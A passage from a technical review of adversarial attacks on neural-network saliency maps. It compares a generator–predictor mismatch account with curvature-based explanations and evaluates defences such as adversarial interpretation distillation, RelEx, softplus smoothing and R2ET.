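The random-target tests address part of the objection. If ADV² could preserve a map only because the altered image stays so close to the original, it would have had trouble making the map show a circle at a random position. But these tests are still attacks, and a better answer would be evidence that maps fail to describe predictors even when nobody is trying to separate the two.

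In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps mainly reflect predictions, using 30,000 small convolutional networks. The networks shared a three-layer design but differed in their *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the optimiser and how the initial weights are set. For each test image, Karimi and colleagues measured how much a different hyperparameter changed the prediction and how much it changed the map. If maps mainly reflect predictions, the two changes should be closely related.

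Their measure of change between two outputs *a* and *b*, which can be predictions or maps, is

$$d(a, b) = 2 - 2 \exp\left( -\gamma \, \| a - b \|^2 \right)$$

This measure is 0 for identical outputs and approaches 2 for very different ones, and γ sets how quickly it rises. The reference is an artificial "explanation" that repeats the prediction and so correlates perfectly with it.

None of the four saliency generators came close to this reference. For gradient maps and integrated gradients, the correlation rose with the network's accuracy but remained moderate. Karimi and colleagues then shuffled the predictions and recomputed each network's maps for a class that another network had predicted. This roughly estimated how much the hyperparameters affected the maps other than through the prediction. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, that was most of the effect. The gap from the reference also grew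 as the networks became more accurate.

This result avoids the circularity because no attacker was involved, but it has the same ambiguity as the random-target tests. Two networks trained with different settings may both predict "dog", one from the head and the other from the tail, and a faithful saliency generator should then give two different maps. Karimi and colleagues argue that hyperparameters shouldn't influence the explanation at all. That seems too strict, because hyperparameters affect the weights, and the weights determine how the network reaches its prediction. The reference that repeats the prediction would not show the difference between head and tail.

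The networks were also tiny, with 4,970 learned numbers each, and Karimi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tested.

An experimenter has to know which pixels the predictor uses to settle whether a map is wrong. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) makes this point about gradient maps. Ranking pixels by gradient size assumes that a larger gradient marks a more relevant pixel. Nobody can test that assumption conclusively without knowing which features a model has learned from real data. The paper therefore introduces an artificial dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative part of the image can appear in different places.

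When an adversarial patch changes the label of an ordinary photograph, we similarly know that the patch caused the change. The "bus" patch that Grad-CAM missed in the test by Subramanya and colleagues is therefore the clearest evidence for misalignment. But this evidence applies only to Grad-CAM, and most of the other patches in the same test did show up.

### Can an exact gradient be misaligned?

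RTS is a separate network that may have learned its task badly, or in a way that works only for ordinary images, so it is clear what it means to call it misaligned with the predictor. A gradient map involves no second model that could be wrong, because software calculates it exactly from the predictor's own weights.

Misalignment in the narrow sense of a faulty second model can't be the general cause of the attacks, because gradient maps don't use a second model and Dombrowski and colleagues could still give photographs false gradient maps of their choosing. It may still contribute to the weakness of RTS, whose maps ADV² preserved almost perfectly in the original experiments.

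Defenders of the explanation can reply that a map may be exact and still describe something other than the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show how this can happen with the gradient of a logit. Suppose someone adds the same function *g(x)* to the logit of every class. The probabilities don't change, because the extra factor cancels:

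$$\frac{\exp(S_c(x) + g(x))}{\sum_k \exp(S_k(x) + g(x))} = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of *g*, which can be anything.

For example, suppose a predictor takes a two-pixel image and computes the logits 3*x₁* for "dog" and *x₁* for "cat". Its probabilities depend only on the difference, 2*x₁*, so the second pixel is irrelevant. The gradient of the dog logit is (3, 0), which correctly highlights only the first pixel. Adding 10*x₂* to both logits leaves every probability the same but changes this gradient to (3, 10). The map is still an exact gradient of the dog logit, but its brightest pixel has no effect on the prediction.

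An attacker who can alter only the image can't add such a function to the model. However, an ordinary training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly stop a network from learning one. This leads Srinivas and Fleuret to ask why real gradient maps look sensible at all. They suggest that the logits contain an implicit model of what the images in each class look like. If exp *S_c(x)*, divided by a constant, is the probability density of an image *x* together with the class *c*, then Bayes' rule gives back the usual softmax probabilities. With equally common classes, the gradient of the logit is also the gradient of the log density of images within the class:

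$$\nabla_x S_c(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c)$$

If the misalignment explanation is right, a map for "dog" marks the pixels that affect how typical the picture is of dogs, which may not be the pixels that distinguish dogs from cats. A leash might be typical of dog photographs and bright in the map, yet have no effect on the prediction if cats in the training set wear leashes just as often.

To test the idea, they trained networks so that the implicit model fitted the real images more closely. The gradient maps became more structured and explained the model better, and making the fit worse had the opposite effect. On CIFAR-100, the closer fit lowered their network's accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%, although they found other settings that reduced accuracy less. The experiment supports a link between gradient maps and the implicit model, but it doesn't rule out other influences on the maps.

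Of the work on the misalignment explanation, this comes closest to identifying something else that a map might describe, but it doesn't carry over directly to the main attacks. Zhang and colleagues differentiate the probability, so a function common to all the logits has no effect on their gradient maps. The radiograph networks give each finding its own probability, so adding a function to all the logits would change the predictions. For these systems, the gradient can still be a partial description, for a simpler reason.

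### Should a map of slopes change when the prediction does?

A gradient map shows how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in each pixel, but it doesn't show the output itself. If the gradient stays constant as the output changes, an attacker can alter an image until its label changes, and the gradient map will be correct and identical before and after the attack.

If this explanation is right, an attack that changes the prediction but preserves the gradient map doesn't reveal a fault in the saliency generator. Expecting the map to change would be a mistake, and so would scoring a generator lower when it doesn't. The prediction-saliency correlation in the radiograph study would have this problem when applied to gradient maps.

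One objection is that people don't read the maps as slopes. A doctor who sees a bright region in a map labeled "melanoma" takes it as the reason for the diagnosis. If the same region would be bright whether the model's answer was "melanoma" or "harmless mole", it can't be the reason for one answer over the other. Zhang and colleagues could reply that this is what they mean by a partial description.

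That reply preserves the misalignment explanation but changes what it implies. The mismatch is now between the quantity the generator computes and the question its user wants answered, so computing the same quantity more accurately won't help. Integrated gradients and CAM do more than measure slopes, because they divide the predictor's output among pixels or regions. Their attributions change when the prediction changes, but completeness determines only the total change.

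The point about slopes also explains only half of the attacks, those that change the label while the gradient map stays the same. It doesn't explain how Dombrowski and colleagues gave a dog's photograph the gradient map of a cat while the network's output typically moved by about 0.001. Their alteration was hard to see but changed the slopes, and the gradient map described them correctly both before and after. Misalignment between the generator and the predictor can't account for this, so the cause must lie in the shape of the function that the predictor computes.

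## Curvature and other rival explanations, which place the cause in the predictor

If an exact gradient map can change completely after an invisible alteration to the image, the predictor's gradient must change quickly between nearly identical images. Several papers try to explain why, and most point to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes.

### Kinks and many dimensions

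Ghorbani and colleagues begin by drawing the predictor's output as a landscape over two pixels, with contour lines joining points of equal height. The gradient at each point is perpendicular to the contour. In a ReLU network, the contours are made of straight segments that meet at corners, so a small change can move an image near a corner onto the next segment, where the gradient points in a different direction. For example, each contour of max(*x₁*, *x₂*) has one corner, where *x₁* = *x₂*.

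*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of saliency methods, describes the same geometry in general terms. A ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear, so its gradient map is piecewise constant. At the border between two pieces, the prediction is continuous but the map jumps. The survey also states that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large. This can't be true of any one network, because a ReLU network has finitely many pieces and therefore finitely many gradients.

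Corners alone don't explain why an ordinary photograph would be close enough to one. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the number of pixels makes up for the small change in each. For a small change δ, the gradient changes by about *Hδ*, where *H* is the *Hessian*, the table of the score's second derivatives. They work this out for a single unit, *S = g(w·x)*, in which the relative change in every pixel's importance is

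$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

If an attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, *w·δ* equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and their Euclidean length is 1, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs. It is 388 for a standard ImageNet picture and 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which fits the finding that CIFAR-10 maps are harder to disturb.

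However, the formula gives the same relative change for every pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total before comparing maps, which cancels any such uniform change. So none of their three attacks could alter the normalised map of the single unit, which they call the simplest model open to attack.

Their appendix has a better model, a network with one hidden layer. Its score is *S = Σ v_j g(w_j·x)*, and its gradient is

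$$\nabla S = \sum_j v_j \, g'(w_j \cdot x) \, w_j$$

This map is a weighted sum of patterns *w_j*, one for each hidden unit, and an attacker can change how much each pattern contributes. If the patterns are perpendicular to one another, the map changes fastest when the image moves along a single pattern, while the score changes fastest when the image moves along the weighted sum. With 100 units contributing equally, these two directions are 84 degrees apart. An attacker can therefore move the image along a single pattern with little effect on the score.

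Ghorbani and colleagues measured a near-right angle on CIFAR-10, in a network retrained with softplus. This only weakly supports the model, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are typically about one degree from perpendicular.

An attacker who wants to change the label also has many directions to choose from. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 images and searched for the smallest change that would alter each label, then for the smallest change perpendicular to the first, and so on. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes became noticeable only after more than 50 such directions. An attacker could look among these directions for one that also preserves the saliency map, but Paiton and colleagues did not compute saliency maps, so their results do not show whether one exists.

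### A limit on how fast the map can turn

Dombrowski and colleagues turned the idea of bending contours into a theorem. The images for which the predictor gives the winning class exactly the same output form a surface in image space, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface everywhere. An attack that holds the output constant moves along the surface, so the gradient can turn only as fast as the surface bends.

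As you move along a sphere of radius *R*, the perpendicular to the surface turns by 1/*R* radians per unit of distance, and 1/*R* is the sphere's curvature. A less regular surface bends by different amounts in different directions. The amounts along a particular set of mutually perpendicular directions are its *principal curvatures*, and λ_max is the one with the largest absolute value.

Let *n = ∇g/‖∇g‖* be the gradient scaled to length 1, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. For two nearby images *p* and *p₀* on the same surface, the theorem states that

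$$\| n(p) - n(p_0) \| \le |\lambda_{max}| \, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C \, d(p, p_0)$$

Here *d* is the length of the shortest path between the images within the surface, β is the sharpness of the softplus function, and *C* depends on the network's weights. The proof has four steps:

1. The slope of softplus is at most 1, and its second derivative is at most β/4. Applying the chain rule through all the layers gives a limit on the size of the Hessian, *βC̃*, where *C̃* is a sum of products of the layers' weight norms.
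2. Along the surface, *n* turns at a rate equal to the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. (Scaling the gradient to length 1 adds another term, but that term points straight out of the surface and drops out.)
3. If the gradient is never shorter than some length *c*, no curvature can exceed *βC̃/c*. This ratio supplies the constant *C*.
4. Adding up the turning along the path gives at most the largest curvature times the path's length.

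For the softplus version of max(*x₁*, *x₂*) with β = 100, the largest curvature is about 71. The points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) have the same output and are about 0.0147 apart along the contour, so *n* can change by at most 1.04 between them, and it actually changes by 0.84. With β = 1, the largest curvature is only 0.71, and both the limit and the actual change are about 0.01.

Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the path between two images within the surface can be much longer than the straight line between them. If the surface folds back on itself, two nearly identical images can lie on opposite sides of the fold and have very different maps.

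The theorem explains less about their own attack than it may seem to. The networks they attacked use ReLUs, which correspond to an infinite β, so the limit is infinite. Even for softplus, the constant *C̃* is likely to be very large. If each of 16 layers had a weight norm of 10, it would exceed 10³². Any limit above 2 excludes nothing, because two unit vectors can't differ by more than 2.

The inequality also guarantees a stable map when curvature is low, but it doesn't guarantee that an attacker can reach a region where curvature is high. The proof covers only gradient maps, although the attack also succeeded against other methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation. The theorem requires the output to stay constant, so it doesn't apply to map-preserving attacks, which change the output.

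The main support for the curvature explanation comes from varying the softplus parameter β. Dombrowski and colleagues plotted the contours of a small random network with two inputs and 50 hidden units and found them visibly smoother with β = 1 than with ReLUs. Lowering β also largely recovered the original saliency map of an altered photograph, and they proposed this as a defence.

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature directly, at 50 points on the boundaries between classes. Two logits are equal at a boundary, so the boundary is a surface of constant output if the output is the difference between them. The average curvature was greater where the boundary separated an image from its adversarial copy than where it separated two test images. Curvature was also more extreme in the directions that attacks use than in random ones. The training method affected curvature far more than the architecture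 or the accuracy did.

These results suggest that predictors have the most curvature in the regions where attackers operate. A direct test would also measure the curvature at the photographs themselves and compare it with how much an attack can change each photograph's saliency map.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) extends the reasoning to integrated gradients. For an activation function *a*, weights *w* and a baseline *u*, changing the image from *x* to *x′* can change the map by at most

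$$\left( \sup |a'| \, \|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sup |a''| \, \|w\|^2 \, \|x - u\| \right) \|x' - x\|$$

The first term would be present even if the gradient were constant, because the method multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline. The second term depends on curvature. It has a factor of one half because points on the path from the baseline to the image move, on average, half as far as the image does. The paper concludes that researchers should change how predictors are trained instead of designing new saliency generators. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also links fragile maps to curvature and lists three earlier works that did so.

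### Expanding the prediction and the map together

The preprint of the chest radiograph study tries to explain both kinds of attack at once. It uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its derivatives there. In its correct form, the argument starts from two lines:

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla g(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} \delta^T H \delta$$

$$\nabla g(x+\delta) - \nabla g(x) \approx H \delta$$

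(The preprint leaves out the factor of one half. This doubles the second-order term but doesn't affect the reasoning.)

Only the first line contains the gradient. If the gradient is large and *Hδ* is small, the output can change enough to reverse the diagnosis while the gradient map hardly changes. The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels is the extreme case, since its Hessian is zero. The preprint attributes such attacks to a lack of "first-order local smoothness", which is a confusing name because the attacks work when the function is steep, and a linear function can be steep while being perfectly smooth.

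To change the map instead, the attacker picks a δ perpendicular to the gradient, so that the first-order term is zero. The output then changes in proportion to the square of the step size, while the map changes in proportion to the step size itself. For example, the function *g = x₁ + 50x₂²* has a gradient of (1, 0) at (0, 0). Raising *x₂* by 0.01 changes the output by only 0.005, but the gradient becomes (1, 1).

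Covering both directions with the same two lines is a real advantage over the other accounts. The details need more care, though.

The preprint multiplies the size of δ by the size of the change in the map to argue that the second-order term is negligible in a map-preserving attack. The argument is valid if both sizes are Euclidean lengths, but it can fail for the usual limit on the change to each pixel. Suppose 10,000 pixels each change by 0.01 and each entry of the gradient changes by 0.001. The product of those two changes is 0.00001, but the contributions of all the pixels can add up to 0.1.

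According to the preprint, the search in map-changing attacks focuses on keeping the first-order term small, which maximises the change in the map. But ignoring the second-order term only allows the map to change. The map moves into the corner because the attacker's loss includes a term that favours that position.

The most serious problem is the Hessian, *H*. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 normally use ReLUs, so *H* is zero almost everywhere and the formula's second line predicts that the map never changes. In the experiments, however, the map moved to the corner of the picture. All of that movement comes from crossing kinks, where the Hessian doesn't exist. The preprint mentions the ReLU, and its drawing, much like the one by Ghorbani and colleagues, shows an image moving past a corner. To match the drawing, the formula would have to describe a smoothed network or compare gradients a finite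 distance apart.

The map-preserving half still holds despite this problem. Within one linear piece, the first-order term gives the exact change in output, and the gradient is constant. A real attack probably crosses many pieces, so their gradients must also be similar.

This half applies only if both maps explain the same output, as they do in the radiograph models. In the ADV² experiments the two maps explained different classes, so a gradient that barely changes would hinder the attack, which depends on curvature even though it aims to preserve the displayed map.

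### Gradients that the training data leave open

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* suggests that training produces such slopes because the training data barely constrain them. Most arrays of pixels look like static, and real photographs probably lie on or near a surface, the *data manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Training constrains the predictor's outputs only on that surface, so it determines the slopes along the surface but not those that point away from it.

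Suppose the manifold has *d* dimensions and the images have *D* numbers. The paper proves that, for any predictor, another one exists that gives the same output for every image on the manifold but has almost any gradient map one chooses. The construction keeps the *d* slopes along the manifold and replaces all the others with the target's values. If the slopes and the target are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference from the target is at most *d/D*. (This guarantee is weak for a mostly dark target. If *d/D* is 0.01 and the target has a value of 0.5 in 2% of its entries and 0 elsewhere, a completely blank map already meets it.)

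In the paper's example, a bank's loan model puts a weight of 0.9 on the applicant's gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights on gender, income and tax become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, and the gradient now makes the model appear to depend almost entirely on income and tax.

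For images, the paper retrained copies of networks on CIFAR-10 and two collections of small greyscale pictures so that every map showed the number 42. The maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2%. When the paper kept only the part of each map along the estimated data manifold, the original and retrained networks gave similar maps. This suggests that the retraining mainly changed slopes in directions that lead away from the data.

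Those experiments don't directly explain attacks on images, because the attacker changed the model. In the bank's model, understating tax by 0.001 raises an application's score by 1, which could change the decision, but leaves the gradient the same. Steep slopes away from the data therefore make map-preserving attacks easy. But no change to an application can alter this model's gradient map, because the weights are the same for everyone. Unconstrained slopes explain a map-changing attack only if they also vary from image to image, which is curvature.

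Srinivas and Fleuret found another freedom that training leaves open, in the function *g(x)* that can be added to every logit without changing the probabilities. The gradient of the log-probability shows what happens to the map:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

$$(\nabla S_c + \nabla g) - \sum_k P_k (\nabla S_k + \nabla g) = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The added gradient cancels in the second line because the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient of the log-probability of "dog" is a multiple of (2, 0), so the gradient for the irrelevant second pixel is zero.

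The example also shows how a shared function could help an attacker. The logit gradients are (3, 10) for "dog" and (1, 10) for "cat", so the displayed map would be brightest at the second pixel whichever class the model predicted. If the shared function were curved, such as 50*x₂*², changing the second pixel's value would change the map without changing any probability.

*DiffGradCAM* (2025) raises a similar concern about class activation maps. Altering an image can increase the logit of a wrong class without changing the predicted label, and a map based on a single logit may not show this.

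Using the probability removes the shared function but leaves other difficulties. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny wave, *ε sin(mx)*, to the training loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. With ε = 0.001 and *m* = 1,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but the wave's slope can swing from +1 to −1 over a step of about 0.003, which is again high curvature. They also say that the loss gradient is close to zero when the network is very confident, so random effects of training can easily dominate the map.

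### Which accounts compete with the misalignment explanation?

The accounts differ in which attacks they cover, and some are compatible with the view that the saliency generator describes only part of the predictor.

| Account | Map changes, prediction fixed | Prediction changes, map fixed | Relation to misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinks and curvature | Yes | Helps when the attacker must match another class's map | Competes |
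| A steep but steady slope | No | Yes, if both maps explain the same output | Restates it |
| Slopes away from the data | Only with curvature | Yes | Restates it and traces it to training |
| A function shared by all logits | Only with curvature | Yes, for maps of single logits | Restates it |

A steep, steady slope is one form of the gap that Zhang and colleagues proposed, because the gradient does not include the output's value. The shared function makes their idea more precise by identifying something in the map that has no effect on the prediction.

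Curvature is a plausible rival explanation for map-changing attacks because it attributes the new map to a real change in the predictor's slopes. The attacks' success with random labels and random maps doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, since we would expect it under either.

Changing the predictor gives more useful evidence. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* found that the gradient maps of ordinary networks can fail badly at marking the features that matter for the task, while those of networks trained to resist attacks succeed. The formula for the map is the same for both, so the difference must come from the predictors.

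An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret complicates this. They replaced the pixels that a map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured how a standard network's accuracy changed. Gradient maps from networks with regularised gradients identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own maps did. Its own maps showed its exact gradients, so exact gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of large pixel changes.

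Curvature may produce the misalignment. If the predictor's slopes stayed the same over a wide region, they would accurately predict the effect of large changes. The faster they vary, the less a map drawn at one image reveals about the predictor's behaviour elsewhere. Srinivas and Fleuret instead attribute their networks' clearer maps to better implicit models of the images, but the training that improves those models acts directly on the gradient and second derivatives of the logits. Networks trained only to keep their gradients small gave similarly clear maps, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

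A deletion test on attacked images could separate these explanations. If an attack has given a photograph of a dog the gradient map of a cat, an experimenter could delete the pixels that the new map marks, restore them, and then delete the pixels that the old map marked. If deleting the new map's pixels lowers the probability of "dog" more, the attack has changed what the predictor relies on, and the new map correctly reflects that change. If deleting the old map's pixels lowers it more, the predictor still relies on the dog, and the new map no longer shows this.

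Researchers could also test these explanations by changing only the generator, computing the map from a smoothed copy of the network while the original still makes the prediction. The map would then describe a slightly different network, so attacks on it should become easier if misalignment is the main cause. If curvature is the main cause, smoothing should make them harder.

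## What defences show about the cause

Defences offer a rough test of what makes these attacks possible, because removing the cause should make the attacks harder. If the cause is misalignment, a better saliency generator should help, and if it is curvature, a smoother predictor should. The results need careful interpretation, because a defence can work for reasons its designers didn't intend, and an attack can fail because the search was poor.

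### Retraining the generator on attacked images

Zhang and colleagues designed *adversarial interpretation distillation* (AID) to narrow the gap they blame for the attacks. AID retrains the saliency generator and leaves the predictor alone. They tried it on RTS, which has weights of its own to retrain. Training alternates between the usual RTS loss and a second one:

$$\ell_{aid}(\theta) = -\| g(x;\theta) - g(A(x);\theta) \|_1$$

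Here *g* is RTS with weights θ, and *A(x)* is the image after ADV², the attack that changes the label but preserves the map. The loss falls as the two maps become less alike, so training pushes RTS to produce visibly different maps for attacked images.

After this training, ADV² no longer produced maps that resembled the clean ones, while the maps of clean images hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues also added random noise at two levels, which made the predictor misclassify 3% and 30% of test images. On misclassified images, the retrained RTS changed its maps much more than the ordinary version did. They conclude that AID makes the generator more sensitive to the predictor's behaviour.

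Another possible reason is that RTS, which runs without access to the predictor once trained, may have learned to recognise the faint pattern that an attack or noise leaves in the pixels. Checking the maps of noisy images that kept their labels would settle this. These images make up about 97% of the test set at the lower noise level. If their maps changed as much as those of misclassified images, AID has made RTS sensitive to noise. The sample maps in the paper all come from misclassified images.

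The second loss also rewards any difference between the maps, so a generator that returned a blank map for every altered image would do well on it. Blank maps would be useful for detecting altered images, but they wouldn't explain the wrong label.

So AID gives the misalignment explanation some support for RTS, but AID can't be applied to gradient maps because they have no weights of their own to retrain.

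### Showing several maps at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose an ensemble, in which the user or a detector sees maps from several unlike generators. The idea comes from their transfer test, where an image altered to preserve one kind of map often failed to preserve the others. But the attacker in that test targeted only one generator. An attacker who knows the whole ensemble can add a term for each map:

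$$\min_{x'} \; -\log P_t(x') + \sum_j \lambda_j \, \| m_j(x') - m_j(x) \|_2^2$$

They raise this possibility themselves and leave both the defence and the adaptive attack for later work.

The experiment would be worth running because it could help identify the cause. If each generator describes a different part of the predictor, adding each one to the ensemble should constrain the attacker further and lower the success rate. If ADV² could still preserve all four maps at once, the four together would have to miss much of what determines the label.

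An ensemble is also hard to use in practice because different generators produce different maps even for the same clean image. Disagreement between maps can't be treated as a sign of attack until the normal amount has been measured. Choosing similar generators would reduce the disagreement, but in the radiograph study, an attack on integrated gradients also largely controlled plain gradient maps.

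### One mask for many noisy copies

Lim, Lee and Kim, in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, blame false maps mainly on the predictor's uneven decision boundaries. Their remedy, *RelEx*, nevertheless works on the generator's side. It makes noisy copies *x_1, …, x_n* of the image and looks for one mask *m* that suits them all:

$$\min_m \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log f(m \odot x_i) + \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 - \frac{\lambda_2}{n} \sum_i \log\left(1 - f((1-m) \odot x_i)\right)$$

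The symbol ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value, and *f* is the probability of the class being explained. The first term favours a mask whose contents lead the model to predict that class in every copy, the second keeps the mask small, and the third favours a mask for which the rest of the image does not lead the model to predict the class.

Lim and colleagues tested the map-changing attacks of Ghorbani and Dombrowski against RelEx, and neither succeeded on any image. They suggest that the changes were too small and leave a proper analysis for later. The search method may also have been unsuitable. RelEx, like MASK, produces its mask by optimisation, and ADV² needed a special nested search to attack MASK, but Lim and colleagues describe no such search in their main text.

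They therefore tested RelEx on images altered to fool other generators. The rank correlation between RelEx's clean and attacked maps was about the same as for the other methods, so this test gave no evidence that smoothing made the maps more stable.

RelEx did far better on a different test, which multiplies the attacked image by its map and checks whether the predictor returns to the original class. RelEx passed almost every time on images from the map-changing attacks, compared with about 83% for Grad-CAM and 60% for RTS. But RelEx chooses its mask to produce a high score for the class being explained, which is nearly what the test measures.

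On CIFAR-10, RelEx also found masks that raised the score of each of the ten classes to nearly 1, using only images from a single class. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that RelEx can find whatever support an image contains for a class. Another reading, less favourable to RelEx, is that a mask that can dim any pixel by any amount can itself act as an adversarial change.

### Smoothing the predictor

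Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing the ReLU with softplus at a low β. For a single unit, the slope of softplus equals the average slope of a ReLU with logistic noise added to its input, so the replacement resembles SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy images.

The smoothed map barely changes under attack, but it reflects the original function less accurately. For max(*x₁*, *x₂*) at (1.00, 0.50), the exact gradient map is (1, 0). Smoothing with β = 1 changes it to (0.62, 0.38), which assigns over a third of the importance to a pixel that has no effect on the output near that point.

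Chen and colleagues compared softplus with other ways of training a stable predictor. One is a curvature penalty. Computing exact second derivatives is extremely expensive, so they did it only for tabular data. The version they also ran on images estimates curvature from two gradients a short distance apart:

$$\frac{\| \nabla f(x + \kappa v) - \nabla f(x) \|_2}{\kappa}$$

where *v* is a direction of length 1 and κ is small. This picks up any kinks between the two points.

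Their own method, *R2ET*, adds a second consideration. Two pixels swap places in the ranking only when the gap between their scores closes. Curvature limits how fast the gap can close, but the size of the gap determines how far it has to close. R2ET therefore trains with

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k} \sum_{j > k} (m_i - m_j) + \lambda_2 \|H\|_2$$

where the pixels are numbered from the highest score down, *L_cls* is the ordinary classification loss and *H* is the Hessian. The middle term widens the gaps between the top *k* pixels and the rest. A faster variant, R2ET-mm, compares only the pairs closest to the cut-off.

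The next table shows the percentage of the top *k* features that remained in the top *k* after an attack designed to change gradient maps. *k* is 50 for the two image collections and 8 for the tabular bank data in the third column.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0 | 66.5 | 83.0 |
| Softplus | 62.9 | 67.2 | 95.4 |
| Curvature penalty | 85.2 | 77.1 | 78.4 |
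| Wider gaps only (R2ET-mm without *H*) | 81.6 | 77.7 | 95.8 |
| Wider gaps and curvature penalty (R2ET-mm) | 85.3 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| Adversarial training | 56.0 | 61.6 | 80.0 |

On images, penalising curvature made the maps markedly more stable, which fits the curvature explanation, but widening the gaps between scores did about as well without a curvature penalty. On the bank data, the curvature penalty reduced stability, perhaps because it also shrank the gaps. Stability seems to depend on how fast the scores can change relative to the gaps between them. On another dataset, the number of steps an attacker needed before the first swap correlated more closely with a measure based on the gaps than with the size of the Hessian.

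The poor result for adversarial training is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. Chen and colleagues used a quick version, in which a one-step search looks for inputs whose maps have changed and the network is then trained to label them correctly. No term in the loss penalises changes to the map.

These tests were fairly demanding in one respect, because the attacker had the weights of each trained network and tried to close the same gaps that R2ET widens. A weaker attack, which only increases the squared distance between maps, would have made the networks look more robust than they were. On ADHD, a dataset of graphs, an ordinary network kept 81.1% of its top 50 features under the weaker attack and only 45.5% under the stronger one.

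Chen and colleagues aimed for similar accuracy across the networks. The one exception they note is the network with the curvature penalty, whose AUC on another set of graphs was about 4% lower than R2ET-mm's.

### Networks that resist wrong labels

An attack that preserves the saliency map works only if the network mislabels the image. Ordinary adversarial training is meant to prevent this by teaching the network to correctly label images altered to cause errors. Several groups noticed that networks trained this way also have gradient maps that look more like the input image.

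Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why with a linear classifier that labels an image by the sign of *z·x*. Its gradient map is *z*. The shortest change that flips the label runs along *z* and has length |*z·x*|/‖*z*‖. That is also a measure of how closely the image matches the map, so for this classifier the two quantities are the same. For any other network with class score *S*, they define the *alignment* as

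$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|}$$

The experiments used 16 networks trained on MNIST and several copies of ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with a different penalty on the gradient of the loss. As the median size of the change needed to flip a label increased, the median alignment rose steadily on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

Networks that are harder to attack tend to have saliency maps that align better with the image, but this relation can fail within a single network. Etmann and colleagues found no visible correlation, across images in one ImageNet network, between how hard an image was to attack and how well its map aligned with the image. They attribute this to the network's non-linearity, and report signs that stronger penalties made the ImageNet networks behave more like linear ones. A linear network's gradient map is the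 same for every image, so networks that behave more linearly may well also resist attacks that change the map, but the paper didn't test such attacks.

Alignment doesn't show that a map is right, either. A map that reproduced the photograph would have the highest possible alignment, whatever the network had used to make its prediction.

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, tried adversarial training on photographs of skin lesions. They trained a ResNet-18 on 2,400 images in three classes, melanoma and two benign conditions. After adversarial training, the gradient maps looked sharper and lay mostly within the lesion. The researchers judged the maps by eye, on clean images that the network had classified correctly.

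Some maps still marked hairs or dark patches, and the maps depended heavily on the budget used in training. In one example, the map mainly marked the hairs at a small budget but shifted to the lesion at a larger one. Very large budgets made the maps noisy. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy. Retraining the later layers in the ordinary way recovered 3% and made the maps less noisy, but accuracy remained below the standard network's.

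Margeloiu and colleagues also compared networks whose training differed only in the random seed, which affects the order of the training images, and found that their saliency maps differed noticeably. The caption doesn't specify whether these networks had adversarial training. The paper attributes the differences to brittle saliency methods, but the predictors themselves may differ, as with the networks that Karimi and colleagues trained. Either way, retraining a model could change the explanation a doctor sees for an unchanged diagnosis.

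### What a certificate guarantees

All these tests depend on which attacks the experimenters tried. A certificate is meant to remove that dependence by guaranteeing that no change to a particular image, up to a given size, can alter a specified feature of its saliency map.

The guarantees in the R2ET paper are weaker than the word "provable" in its title suggests. Chen and colleagues use the curvature at an image to prove a lower bound on the average gap between two pixels' scores near it. For max(*x₁*, *x₂*) at (1.00, 0.99), the gap is 1 and the curvature is 0, so the bound is 1. But on the way to (0.99, 1.00), the gap is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so the average is 0. The bound fails here because the curvature at the starting point doesn't reflect the kink where *x₁* = *x₂*. They also prove a maximum number of steps an attack can take before it succeeds or stops, but the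 attack may succeed much sooner.

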